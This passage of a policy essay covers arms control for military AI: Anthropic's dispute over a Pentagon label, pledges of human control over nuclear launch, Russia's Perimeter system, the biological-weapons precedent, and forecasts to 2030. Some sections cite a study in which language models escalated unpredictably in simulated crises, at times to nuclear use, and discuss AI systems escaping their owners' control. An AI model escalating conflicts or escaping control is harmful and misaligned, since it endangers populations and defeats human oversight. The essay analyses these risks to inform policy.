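On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. Meanwhile, the 2018 label keeps Claude out of the military's systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon.

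### How Anthropic's position compares with Meselson's

Amodei had at least as much access to officials as Meselson did. He exchanged emails and draft clauses with an under secretary for three months and met Secretary Hegseth in person. But Meselson sent his papers to Kissinger while the government was still deciding its policy, and the civilians at the top of the Pentagon already tended to agree with him. By the time Amodei met Hegseth, the Secretary had settled the policy and put it in writing, and only the terms of one contract were still open.

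Former service secretaries, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The courts were deciding whether the label was legal, not whether the United States should build autonomous weapons.

The arguments differed too. Meselson could argue that a nuclear power had no use for biological weapons, but nobody at Anthropic could say the same of autonomous weapons. Amodei's claim that present models are unreliable is credible because a developer knows its models' failures better than most customers do, but the claim gets weaker as the models improve. A general could accept it and still want the weapons in two years. His objection to surveillance was closer to a moral one. The Pentagon denied wanting to do any such thing, so officials seem unwilling to defy this taboo openly, though it was not strong enough to get the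 limit into Anthropic's contract.

Meselson did not make his living by selling to the Army, so officials could ignore him but had little to take away. Anthropic stood to lose its $200 million agreement directly, and it told Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars because many of its customers also work for the government. It refused anyway, and may have benefited. The D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. A smaller supplier might not be able to afford to refuse, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

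The objectors differed most in what they could stop. Meselson could not have stopped the Army's work by refusing to take part, because the Army had its own scientists, but once Nixon decided to renounce biological weapons, it did not matter who else could have made them. Anthropic could withhold only its own model, and the Pentagon had a replacement the same day, much as it had found other contractors for Maven in 2018.

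Moving the classified work to replacements took more than six months. The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help with Mythos, a newer model valued for cybersecurity, after calling the company a security threat. A developer with a clear technical lead therefore has some bargaining power, but only until its rivals catch up. If all the leading developers had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice. The OpenAI and Google employees who backed Anthropic in court could not commit their companies to refusing those uses, and both companies signed.

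Congress may protect companies that refuse the Pentagon's contract terms in future. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing before Lin, reports that a draft defence bill would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for refusing. The Pentagon could still buy what it wanted from another company. By contrast, Senator McIntyre's 1969 amendment restricted what the Pentagon could do with its weapons.

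## Human control over nuclear launch decisions

Although the Pentagon would not let Anthropic limit how it used AI, the American government has promised since 2022 to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made the same promise, and China joined the United States in a similar statement in 2024. No other military use of AI has brought rival powers so close to agreement. But the promises are short and voluntary, and they cover little of what armed forces want AI to do in their nuclear systems.

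### Warning, planning and the order to launch

A nuclear power needs a system that detects an attack, informs the leader and carries the leader's order to the crews. American satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars then track the warheads. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take less than half that. Once officers had checked the warning, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

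AI could speed up nearly every step around the launch decision. Software could compare readings from many sensors, find mobile launchers in satellite pictures, draw up possible responses and route messages around damaged links. In a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), Alice Saltini weighs the benefits of better intelligence and a clearer picture of events against the risks of unreliable outputs, cyberattacks and decisions that depart from what leaders intended. The same volume explains that neural networks learn from vast amounts of data, but nobody has data on a real nuclear missile attack, so a warning system would have to learn from test launches and simulations.

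On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Better software might have caught the mistake by checking one sensor against another, but it might also have made the false warning so convincing that Petrov believed it.

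### The pledges of 2022 to 2024

In June 2022 the British defence ministry promised to keep Britain's nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI. The United States, Britain and France then pledged, in a joint paper for that summer's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In October the Pentagon put nearly the same words into its Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy.

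Washington had less success in spreading the pledge. In February 2023 it proposed a declaration on military AI to other governments, and the first version included the nuclear commitment. The commitment had been removed by November, when many governments began to endorse the declaration.

Congress has not turned the pledge into a firm ban either. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to bar funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass, but the defence act for 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. A later Congress or president could set that statement aside much more easily than a ban on spending.

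When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of Chinese reluctance to hold nuclear arms talks, so even one sentence was an advance. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to it. The Edge Singapore reported that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that neither country had seemed about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI.

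### Russia's semi-automatic system

Russia has made no comparable pledge about AI. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but Russia also inherited a Soviet system that would let the country retaliate after its leaders were dead.

David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a nuclear command system that the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, and checked whether the links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

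Perimeter's designers considered leaving out the officers but rejected the idea. Valery Yarynich, who worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, argued that Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. This is a fair argument for some automation, but it depends on accurate sensors. Perimeter also did little to deter anyone at first, because the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

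A law North Korea passed in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify how the strike would be launched. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a decision by a machine.

### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It demanded "human control and oversight" of these systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN record. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Russia, the United States, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, an international affairs school in Singapore.

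Three of the governments that voted against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) had themselves promised human control in 2022. The wording may partly explain their votes. Their own pledge covered actions critical to a decision, whereas the resolution covered whole command and communication systems. Its preamble also reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, which nuclear powers are usually reluctant to endorse.

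The Trump administration had a broader objection. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes American diplomats on a companion resolution about military AI in general. They feared "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, and the association sees the nuclear vote as part of the same outlook. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, interprets the result as another split between states with nuclear weapons and those without. That seems right about the vote, but Washington and Beijing were still willing to discuss the subject with each other.

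### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) predicted that China would not talk about the size of its arsenal, but suggested that the two leaders could compare their fears about AI and nuclear escalation.

In September Xi paid a state visit to Washington. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the Chinese account included the statement that AI "must be kept under human control". This wording is broader and vaguer than the Lima sentence. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The American side called the subject "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) called it AI.

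The incident channel could matter for nuclear weapons. Shortly before the visit, American and Chinese security experts asked both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A phone call could help if the leader who received it believed the caller.

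Before the November meeting, Erica Lonergan pointed out that none of this restrains either country's AI or provides for enforcement or verification. She compared the dialogue and the channel to the voluntary measures that Washington and Moscow used in the Cold War to reduce secrecy and the danger of accidental escalation, and thought they should be judged by the same standard.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If both governments mean this, the agreement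 extends well beyond nuclear launch. But a minister's summary on television is weaker than the wording the White House published in 2024, and the word "major" is open to wide interpretation. On the same day, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

Russia joined China and the United States in Shenzhen for a three-way summit on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. The declaration would have been an obvious place for Moscow to accept the principle of human control that Washington and Beijing had already endorsed, though it is not publicly known whether anyone asked it to.

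### Why governments accepted this limit

Leaders do not want to give up the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear strike, and every other nuclear power also keeps that authority close to the top. A general who proposed giving it to software would be asking the leader to surrender the most important power of the office. Commanders also have reason for caution, because they are responsible for weapons that must work when ordered and never go off otherwise.

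A strong nuclear power also gains very little from automatic launch. Most of the time between a warning and a launch is spent detecting the attack, confirming it and reaching the leader, and AI can shorten those steps without deciding whether to launch. The United States, Russia, Britain and France can hide missiles on submarines, so they could still retaliate days after an attack. A Ukrainian drone unit short of pilots gains much more from autonomy.

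In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin warned in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an automated system that would act on decisions made beforehand. Their concern about time is reasonable, but making the weapons and the chain of command harder to destroy can address the same problem without trusting a sensor with the decision. General Jack Shanahan, then the Pentagon's AI chief, strongly favoured military AI but said that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate. A country with few weapons and a vulnerable leadership has more to gain from automatic retaliation, which may be why North Korea wrote it into law.

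The third reason is that a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on the country that made the mistake and could kill millions in countries that had no part in it. A government therefore benefits from keeping people in charge of its own weapons even if its rival does not. Most arms control agreements require some confidence that the other side is complying, because a state that disarms alone may be worse off. But each side would want to follow this rule anyway, so Biden and Xi could announce it without asking for inspections.

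### What the statements leave open

None of these statements defines human control, and they differ in scope. The 2022 pledge covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out, so it might require people to check the output of a warning system. The Lima statement covers only the decision. Under either statement, it is hard to say whether Perimeter's officers would provide human control. They could refuse to launch, but they would be underground with no orders, and almost everything they knew would come from the system that had just given them authority to launch.

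States can't verify each other's promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program approves a launch order, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its command software. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter launch system secret for years. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, is more optimistic about agreements in general. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, which leaves time to write rules, and that commercial AI comes with testing standards that are already partly public. Two governments could agree on such tests, but each would still have to take the other's word about which software it had installed.

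According to the same study, governments find it easy to reject a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but the military consequences of AI depend more on how organisations use it than on any single model. A president would probably never see the raw sensor data. Officers would report a conclusion. If software had combined the readings, ranked the responses and attached a probability to each, the president would be choosing from a list that the software had largely written. Israeli officers approving Lavender's suggestions were reportedly in a similar position, though a president would have far more at stake.

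Some evidence suggests that advice from AI could make escalation more likely. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival countries in a simulated crisis. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment is weak evidence about present systems, because the models are now well out of date and they made the decisions with no person to overrule them. It does suggest that a command staff should test an advisory model for a bias towards escalation before relying on it.

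A government that wanted a stricter rule could start with its attack-warning systems. The United States already looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar, before it treats an attack as real. If the same AI model interpreted data from both, one error could produce two confirmations that appear independent. A commitment not to use the same software for both would be more definite than any of the statements since 2022, and a government could adopt it on its own.

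## What the biological weapons record predicts for military AI

Rival governments have agreed that people should control nuclear launches, but they gave up very little by agreeing, as did the United States when it renounced biological weapons. Scholars who have compared many more weapons find that states mostly give up those they don't much need. They also find that limits on weapons have to meet other conditions, some of which are especially hard to meet for AI.

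### When limits on weapons last

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to recent treaties on cluster munitions. They think success depends on whether states want the limit and whether it can work in practice. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political order or making a crisis worse. A workable limit needs a clear rule that armies can follow in battle and a way for each side to see what the others are doing. It also helps if only a few states have to agree.

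Military value matters most in whether states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, and states keep them because they are far more useful. But gas also has real military value, and most armies have still given it up, partly for fear of retaliation in kind.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has been a success. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies may still dazzle enemy soldiers for a few seconds, which is almost as useful in a fight. The drafters defined the weapon by its purpose, so the rule did not depend on predicting how lasers would develop. Horror alone can't explain the ban, since the laws of war still allow armies to kill enemy soldiers.

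The rules on submarine warfare failed. Under the old law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for a rescued crew. In the First World War Britain armed its merchant ships and told captains to fire on or ram submarines. Germany mostly followed the rules at first, then wavered, and in January 1917 abandoned them. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the rules. Germany loosened its compliance within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1939, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

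Scharre and Lamberth draw on Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies can most easily keep to limits that are simple and conspicuous. "No gas" is such a limit, but "some gas" raises questions about when and where. A rule that a person must approve every drone strike looks more like the submarine rules, because an army that obeyed it would lose attacks to jamming, the problem that made it want autonomy.

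Horror is as hard to measure as a taboo, so once states have given up a weapon, it is easy to conclude that it must have seemed horrible enough to give up.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, though it would save money, because inspectors would learn too much about their militaries. Letting inspectors in could remove each side's fear that the other would cheat, which is the usual explanation, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also finds out how to attack it. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat, and often no level of openness meets both conditions.

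They set this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Without inspections, an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the cheat gains from getting the weapons, compared with having no agreement, and k is the cost of trying for one period. λ is the chance that one period's effort succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side's spies and satellites detect an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the weight both sides give to the future. The left-hand side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

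Take invented values of 10 for S, 1 for k, 0.1 for λ and close to 1 for δ. If G is 50, the agreement needs a τ of at least a third. If G is 15, it holds even when τ is zero. If G falls below 10, the state would not arm even without an agreement, a case that Coe and Vaynman set aside as uninteresting. The American position on biological weapons in 1971 was close to this last case, which is why Washington could sign a treaty without inspections. Inspections raise τ, but in the model they also leave the inspected state worse off in any later conflict.

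Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq, on the great powers between the world wars and on the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Limits on battleships worked for a time in the 1920s and 1930s because spies could check them. On Iraq, they argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he feared that Washington would use their findings to overthrow him, not because he had something to hide. This explanation fits the years after 1995 much better than the years before, when he was hiding Al Hakam.

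Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how bad the problem is depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze long-range missiles, largely because missiles and space rockets used similar launch pads and Washington wanted to inspect both. By the 1970s the missiles were in silos, so satellites could tell them from space rockets. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and agreements followed.

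Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is used everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Of the 24 technologies they studied, it contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only arms control agreement they found there is the 1972 Convention, which they count as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance with it. The Convention does support what they say about verification, but most parties seem to have kept their promise anyway, so an agreement can survive in the dead zone if few states want to cheat.

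They put AI in the dead zone too and expect the obstacles to controlling it to be "insurmountable". This goes beyond their evidence, because their list leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, and most military AI is of that kind. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

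### Five uses of AI

The table applies the causes from the biological weapons cases to five uses of AI. "Helps" means that a factor makes a lasting limit more likely, and "hinders" means less likely. Poor controllability helps, since an army has less reason to want a weapon it cannot direct. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because value and support within the armed forces mattered most in the historical cases.

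| Factor | Autonomous anti-personnel weapons | AI targeting aids | AI launch decisions | AI used to design biological weapons | Highly capable general systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value over substitutes | Hinders: one soldier could launch dozens | Hinders: they propose targets faster than analysts can | Helps: hidden submarines already secure retaliation | Helps: nuclear powers have surer weapons | Hinders: they are useful for almost everything |
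| Controllability | Mixed: armies can confine them to an area, but they may mistake civilians for soldiers | Mixed: officers can check the results but may not | Helps: one false alarm could start a war | Helps: disease may spread back to the attacker | Helps: owners might lose control, though the risk is disputed |
| Support within the armed forces | Hinders: the Pentagon has a new command for autonomous warfare | Hinders: they are already in heavy use | Helps: commanders are wary | Helps: no armed force openly asks for it | Hinders: the Pentagon wants leading models for all lawful uses |
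| Stigma | Mixed: wide dislike, which weakens when they protect one's own troops | Hinders: the strikes look like ordinary ones | Helps: hardly any government defends the idea | Helps: it inherits the revulsion against germ warfare | Mixed: people fear them and use them |
| Scientists' influence | Mixed: letters shaped the debate but not the arsenals | Hinders: Google left Maven and others took over | Mixed: leaders hardly needed persuading | Mixed: the same tools help medicine | Mixed: those who know the risks best also sell the systems |
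| Leading powers' interest in stopping others | Mixed: cheap drones help weak states, but strong ones want them too | Hinders: the leaders see an advantage to keep | Helps: a rival's mistake could destroy them | Helps: they fear weak states and terrorists | Mixed: each fears the other's system and wants its own first |
| Detectability of cheating | Hinders: the same drone can run different software | Hinders: the software sits inside headquarters | Hinders: command systems are secret | Hinders: the work can look like medical research | Mixed: large computing centres are visible, but research is easier to hide |

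Cheating is hard to detect in almost every column, including the two where limits already exist. Detection matters less when a state has little to gain by cheating, as in the inequality above.

Campaigners most want a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people, and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Such a ban is simpler than a rule about human control, and might come closer to a rule as simple as "no gas", but another country could not check compliance by looking at a drone. Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones whatever their software, which outsiders could check. Russia and Ukraine would refuse, because both armies depend on piloted drones that this rule would also ban. Meanwhile, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold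 a machine accountable'*). Its officers will presumably have budgets and careers to defend, whereas supporters of the American biological programme hardly managed to defend theirs in 1969.

The 1972 Convention already covers biological weapons designed with AI, so the question is whether states will keep to their renunciation. In 2025 American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, thinks AI will make sophisticated weapons easier to design but not easier to use. He is probably right about the near future, but in the longer run better design might remove some of the unpredictability that put armies off biological weapons. States without nuclear weapons would have the most reason to be interested in them.

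The most capable general systems are the hardest to score. Training them takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines agreements that set a threshold of computing power and check every AI chip above it. It covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, the kinds that helped defeat the Convention's inspection protocol in 2001.

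Developers also improve systems through better algorithms, and that research is harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, including whistleblowers, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence work. Some of these methods are not ready to use. The biological record supports using whistleblowers, since the defections of Pasechnik and Hussein Kamel exposed hidden weapons work.

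*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes a larger role for scientists in negotiations and treats the difficulty of verifying the 1972 Convention as a close parallel. Meselson's example suggests a more limited role. His arguments worked where officials could use them against generals who cared little about keeping the weapons. AI researchers could do something similar by documenting how often a particular system fails, but the armed forces will use the same reports to fix it.

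### Where the analogy breaks down

The ban on biological weapons covered one kind of weapon, and anyone could understand the rule "no germs". Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, so a rule of "no AI" would be like a promise in 1890 to fight without industry. They think the best precedent is the period around 1900, when governments tried to restrict particular products of industry, such as gas shells, submarines and bombs dropped from balloons, with very mixed results. This does not rule out limits on AI, but governments will have to negotiate each use separately, and an agreement on nuclear launch may do little to restrict targeting aids.

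The leading states also want the military AI they would have to renounce. Lena Trabucco observes in a Hoover Institution essay that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and finds that biological and chemical weapons had low strategic value and conventional substitutes for most purposes. No drug company's business depended on biological weapons, whereas commercial competition, the paper adds, would push AI forward even if the armed forces stopped competing.

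Unlike the nuclear powers when they renounced biological weapons, a country that leads in AI has no better weapon in reserve, so its proposals to limit AI tend to look like attempts to keep its lead. This need not prevent an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that governments have often sought both advantage and stability in the same treaty, as Nixon did with the 1972 limits on missile defences. But seeking advantage does make the other side suspicious, and Lewis warns that China might enter AI talks mainly to slow the United States.

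The most serious difference between biological weapons and AI may be how fast AI is improving. Nixon could judge biological weapons by what they already were, but governments are judging AI by what it might become, as the Soviet leadership did with genetics in 1971. The Soviet expansion is therefore a better guide than the American renunciation to how governments behave when scientists promise rapid progress. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and concludes that an AI agreement would need ways of adapting to rapid change. The 1972 Convention has adapted because it defines what is banned by its purpose, though that also makes compliance hard to verify.

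Military AI is easier to control than biological weapons in one respect. Training a leading AI system still takes a great deal of hardware, while a government can grow enough bacteria for a weapon from a vial. This advantage may not last, since Scharre and Lamberth point out that more efficient methods could put such systems within reach of smaller buyers. It also ends once a model is trained, because the model can then be copied as easily as bacteria can be regrown.

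### Could a shared fear do the work of low utility?

People who expect AI systems to become far more capable have a good reply. If a system might escape its owner's control, it threatens the owner as well as the enemy, and its great power is a reason to avoid it. Governments that believed this would each have reason to hold back even if others did not, as they do with launching nuclear weapons, so verification would matter much less.

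The reply depends on what governments believe about their own systems. A leader who thinks only the rival's engineers are careless will want to go faster. The fear would also have to outweigh a very large prize, which grows as the systems become more capable. The Soviet biological programme continued for more than a decade after the Sverdlovsk deaths, perhaps because the risk fell on people other than the leaders. A system that threatened the leaders' hold on power might worry them more.

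Scholars disagree about whether nuclear scares lead to arms control agreements. Lewis credits the Cuban Missile Crisis with inspiring a generation of them. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the false alarms and technical failures of the Cold War did much to make governments more open to arms control. Both could be right, because the missile crisis frightened leaders personally and in public, while few people outside the command system knew about most of the false alarms. An analysis in *War on the Rocks* finds that states have reached agreements in tense times as well as calm ones, so hostility between the powers need not prevent one.

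So far, Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk and to report incidents to each other. This shows some shared worry, but neither has slowed its own work because of it. Fear of losing control might become strong enough to motivate restraint in military AI, as low military utility did for biological weapons. The clearest sign would be a leading government restraining its own developers without waiting for its rival, as Nixon did when he renounced biological weapons in 1969.

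### Predictions to 2030

The predictions below assume that armed forces rarely give up what they value, that stigma affects what governments say more than what they own, and that limits last without inspections when cheating brings little gain. The probabilities are rough judgements made in December 2026.

- The parties to the CCW will not adopt a binding protocol that prohibits autonomous weapons by the end of 2028 (about 95 per cent). A voluntary framework would fit the prediction. A binding ban that Washington and Moscow both accepted would be strong evidence that diplomacy or stigma can remove a weapon that armies want.
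- Supporters have about an even chance of opening a separate treaty for signature by the end of 2030. If they do, the United States, Russia, China and Israel will all stay out (95 per cent). A signature from any of the four would count against the prediction, and so, to a lesser degree, would Ukraine's ratification of a complete ban while it was still at war.
- The United States and Israel will both still be using AI targeting aids at the end of 2030 (97 per cent). New rules, if they come, will cover procedure, such as how long an officer must spend on each target. Either government could prove this wrong by ending the practice without a replacement.
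- At the end of 2027 at least two leading American developers will be supplying the Pentagon on terms that allow all lawful uses (95 per cent). If several developers refused the same use together and the Pentagon accepted a limit stricter than the law, scientists and companies would have more power than the record suggests.
- The United States, Britain, France and China will still publicly support human control over nuclear use at the end of 2030 (90 per cent). Russia will probably have made a similar statement by then (60 per cent), because it would cost Moscow little. An official doctrine that let software order a launch would be the clearest evidence against the first part. If Russia keeps refusing, it may value automatic retaliation more than its doctrine admits.
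- No state will leave the 1972 Convention or announce an offensive biological programme by the end of 2030 (95 per cent). According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), no party has ever withdrawn. This is a weak test, since a government would almost certainly cheat in secret. Documents or a defector showing that a state had started a programme because it expected AI to make the weapons more predictable would count for more, even if they surfaced years later.
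- The United States and China will not have an agreement in force by the end of 2028 that limits their most capable AI systems and lets each check the other (95 per cent). Such an agreement would be the best evidence that shared fear can do what low utility did for biological weapons. The opposite evidence would be a serious incident that both governments blamed on a system escaping its owner's control, followed by a year in which neither restricted its own developers.
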